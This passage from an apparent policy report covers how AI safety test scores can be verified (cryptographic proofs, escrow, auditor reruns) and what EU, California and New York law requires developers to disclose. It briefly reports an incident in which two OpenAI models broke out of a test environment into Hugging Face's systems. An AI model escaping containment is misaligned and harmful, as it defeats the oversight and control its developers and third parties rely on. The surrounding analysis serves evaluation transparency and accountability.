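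The largest language model South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. One proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Checking it took 2.69 seconds. Every token a language model writes needs a separate proof. At that rate, proving 400 responses of 100 tokens each would take about three and a half years of machine time, though many machines could share the work.

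Later methods are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took under half a second. These times cover only the operations the team benchmarked, on sequences of 512 tokens.

The method also proves a simpler result than a typical safety score. An auditor supplies fixed sequences, and the developer proves the model's score on them, using the same measure as in training. In most safety tests, the model writes its own response and a grader judges it. If the grader is another large language model, the developer would also have to prove the grader's calculation.

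Rajore and colleagues tested a different cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange scrambled data and neither side learns the other's secret. Each item took 12.3 seconds on Llama 2 7B, about 230 times as long as an ordinary run, and required sending roughly 39 gigabytes of data. Their version assumes that both sides follow the agreed procedure, so it would keep a test private from a curious developer but wouldn't catch one that substituted the weights of a safer model.

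### Simpler measures

Most developers could do something useful without any of this machinery.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open | Closest real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample items | Readers can judge the style and difficulty of the test | Whether the sample is typical | One of Gray Swan's cheating scenarios, described in press coverage |
| Public companion set | Outsiders can run similar items themselves | Whether the two sets really match | AILuminate's practice prompts, alongside its hidden ones |
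| Escrowed copy | An independent body holds the exact file | Whether the developer used that file | METR's access to an unredacted Anthropic report |
| Rerun by an auditor | Someone independent checks the score | Whether the auditor is competent and impartial | Gray Swan's private attacks on GPT-6 Astra |
| Attested hardware | The result is tied to particular software and files | Quality of the test; trust in the hardware | The Gemini pilot |
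| Cryptographic proof | The output is tied to particular weights | Quality of the test; high cost | Research demonstrations |

Publishing sample items takes the least work, but publishing a companion set can also expose leakage. Suppose a developer writes 800 requests, publishes a random half and keeps the other half secret. A later model scores 96% on the public half and 88% on the private half. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the model has probably trained on the public items or something close to them. The comparison works only if the split was random, because publishing the easier items could produce the same gap without any leakage.

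A hash is useless once the developer has lost or deleted the file, but an independent body that holds a copy in escrow can still open that copy years later. McCaslin and colleagues advise showing dangerous details to an independent body, which is close to escrow. METR's case is only a partial precedent because METR received a report rather than a set of test items.

A rerun by an auditor checks the most, because a competent auditor can question the items, settings and grader as well as repeat the calculation. Gray Swan's work on Astra is also only a partial precedent, because Gray Swan used its own attacks. To rerun a developer's private test, an auditor would need the developer's files and cooperation, which evaluators with employee-like access might get. Even then, the auditor might not be able to rule out serious deception by the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and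 colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors do so, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

Honest mistakes are easier to catch, and an auditor who understands the test can be better at catching them than cryptography. If OpenAI had run HealthBench in an enclave with the wrong settings, the attestation would have been valid, but Astra's score would still have been wrong.

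## What laws and official guidance require

Developers volunteered most of the details in the system cards discussed earlier, but the law now requires some disclosure. The European Union's regulator has been able to enforce rules for the most advanced models since August 2, 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws require different disclosures to the public and to regulators, so one may learn something about a test that the other doesn't.

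| | The developer must publish | It must send to a regulator | It must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of its Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full Model Report, normally by launch | A detailed description of its evaluations, for at least 10 years after launch |
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report, with summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | The original text of anything it redacts, for five years |

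New York's law largely follows California's. NIST, the US standards agency, has also drafted guidance on running tests, but nobody has to follow it.

### Who the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

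The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the one relevant to this report. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

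According to CSET, signing the Code gives companies a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. But the Code itself (Samwald et al.) states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The safety chapter covers only systemic risks. Every signatory has to assess four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for others. The Code gives violent and hateful content as examples to consider, but each company judges whether they amount to systemic risks from its model. OpenAI might therefore never have to report its hateful content score to the regulator, but it would find it much harder to leave out a test of whether a model refuses to help with a biological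 weapon.

### What the EU regulator receives

A signatory sends its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each evaluation relevant to a systemic risk, the report must contain:

- all the results
- a description of the tests and tasks, how the company ran and scored them, and how it drew out the model's full abilities
- a comparison of scores across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where applicable
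- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks

The report must also describe the versions of the model on the market and include the system prompt. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI didn't state whether the system prompt contained a refusal policy. Including the prompt would have helped readers check, although the prompt used in a test may differ from the one customers get. A company can't redact the report it sends to the AI Office unless a national security law requires it to.

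Five samples show what a test is like, but they are too few to check a score. If a model failed 28 of 400 requests, five random samples would contain no failures about 69% of the time, and the AI Office would need about 40 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The company also has to add any other responses that materially affect the understanding of a risk, which should include the worst failures. But the rule on samples covers only inputs and outputs, so the AI Office might not see how the grader judged them.

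The Code's requirement of reproducibility comes closest to requiring exact identification. Samwald and colleagues define it as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, methods, code and test conditions, so that other researchers can validate them. Using the same input data requires knowing which file it was. However, a company can demonstrate reproducibility in several ways, such as securely giving the AI Office adequate amounts of test data and code, citing a successful reproduction by a third party, or citing its use of public technical standards. The requirement also applies only to full risk assessments, not to the lighter tests that companies run during development.

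If a company updates its Model Report, it must add a change log with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update, which is more than most system cards offer. But the log records changes to the report, and the Code doesn't explicitly require a company to retest an earlier model when it changes a test.

### What the EU requires companies to keep and publish

Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide it to the AI Office on request. The retention rule doesn't mention the test items, responses or verdicts, so a company could apparently keep the description but delete the files needed to check it.

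The duty to publish is much weaker. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Code without publishing which dataset versions or graders it used.

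Under the Code, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models after launch, and normally can't delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. It's unclear whether this limit would have covered METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report, which Anthropic had the right to veto, because METR was reviewing an internal document rather than testing a model on the market.

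### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can ask companies for more than the Code requires them to provide. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, the Act lets the Office demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

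The AI Office began using the first of these powers on August 24, when it sent out its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Models released before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

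A regulator with strong powers can still learn of an incident only when the public does. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

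### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, but the report doesn't have to be detailed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it must state the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarize catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in a system card. Those making less than $500 million face a less stringent version of the requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

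A summary that omits the dataset version and the grader's name would probably satisfy SB 53. A developer could write that it tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, that the model refused nearly every request, and that one outside firm took part. This would cover the assessment, its result and the evaluator's role. Like the EU's rules, SB 53 mostly doesn't cover tests of less extreme harms, such as insults or bad medical advice.

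California's regulator doesn't get much more detail about tests than the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are confidential and, according to CalMatters, exempt from public records requests. But they only summarize the assessments, and they concern internal use rather than the risks of a released product.

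SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the final bill exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An honest mistake, such as xAI's description of English-only tests as multilingual, would probably be exempt even if the tests had concerned catastrophic risks.

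New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the changes. Developers will have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law does not require third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but it does require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

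A bare summary will probably be enough in New York too, at least at first. But the law lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules for implementing it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office might be able to specify what a summary must contain.

Congress could override both state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also give AI companies a duty of care. Neither draft had become law when these reports appeared, so neither displaced state law. If Congress passed one, its effect on safety scores would depend on whether it included its own reporting duty.

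### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that the draft aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible, and that adoption is voluntary. The recommendations cover both benchmark design and the reporting of results, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST accepted comments until March 31.

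The law doesn't require developers to follow the guidance, and those that follow it don't have to send their records to anyone. Customers could still write it into contracts, and other agencies could borrow from it. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups welcomed the draft as a way to improve reproducibility.

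In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published related guidance on automated evaluations. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, including the refusal tests that produce many safety scores, and doesn't cover how to interpret results. It refers readers to AI 800-2 for problems specific to agents.

### One refusal score under these rules

Northlake, the invented company whose model Heron 2 refused 93.0% of harmful requests, has a complete record of its test. Suppose Northlake is a large developer that has signed the Code, and all the requests concern biological weapons. The table shows the minimum it would have to disclose about each component.

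| Component | To the public, under SB 53 | To the AI Office, in the Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A summary | The full result |
| Test items | A summary of the assessment | A description and five random samples |
| Filtering | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Prompt template | Nothing specific | A description, and perhaps the full text in the samples |
| Model snapshot | The model it is deploying | A description of the versions on the market |
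| Run settings | Nothing specific | A description |
| Safeguards | Nothing specific about the test | A description of the safeguards and their limitations |
| Grader and rubric | Nothing specific | A description of how it scored the test |
| Calculation | Nothing specific | Part of the description of scoring |

The public summary under the EU Code could be as brief as California's. Neither has to mention the 12 duplicates that Northlake removed, or that a model called Warden 1 judged the responses.

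The AI Office would get a description of most components but might not get an exact identification of any. It could then ask for the request file, the hashes and the 400 verdicts, and use Northlake's record to check that the files matched. If Northlake had kept only a description, the AI Office could ask questions or run its own tests on the model, but it couldn't audit the original score.

Northlake later regraded the same responses with a newer snapshot of Warden 1, and the score fell to 90.5%. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but not when it regrades old responses, so the public might never learn of the lower score. Under the Code, Northlake would have to update its Model Report promptly only if the lower score materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable. Otherwise, the AI Office might learn of the score in the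 next regular update, which is due at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

### Flexible wording or fixed fields

Lawmakers could close many of these gaps by listing the facts that companies must report with every score. The main argument against such a list is that tests change faster than laws. A form written for chatbots in 2023 might have required the temperature setting, which testers can't change for some newer models, and left out the scaffold. Companies would then spend time filling in fields that no longer mattered, and might treat a completed form as proof of a good test.

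Samwald and colleagues give further reasons for flexibility. They want the level of detail to be proportionate to the risk. They also let smaller companies submit less detailed Model Reports where their size and capacity require it. They argue that a company that finds a better way to assess a risk should get credit for it, which is difficult if the rules specify the old method.

The case for fixed fields is that vague duties are hard to enforce. A regulator can see at once that a report doesn't name the grader, but to show that a "summary" is too brief, it has to argue about what the word means. Flexible wording also lets companies with something to hide give the vaguest description the law allows. Readers can't compare two companies' scores if one reports only its exclusions and the other only its token limit.

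Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and finds that it meets ten principles of AI governance only partially or vaguely. Those principles cover far more than test reporting, so the finding only weakly supports fixed fields.

Most objections to fixed fields apply to rules about how to run a test, and much less to rules about identifying it. Whatever form tests take in five years, they will still involve a version of the items, a version of the model and a method of judging the responses. A law could require developers to state these, along with how many items they ran and how many they left out, and let them write "not applicable" with a reason. Developers could give dangerous details only to the regulator.

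New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required large developers to keep enough information about their tests for third parties to replicate the procedure. The amended law follows California's approach instead.
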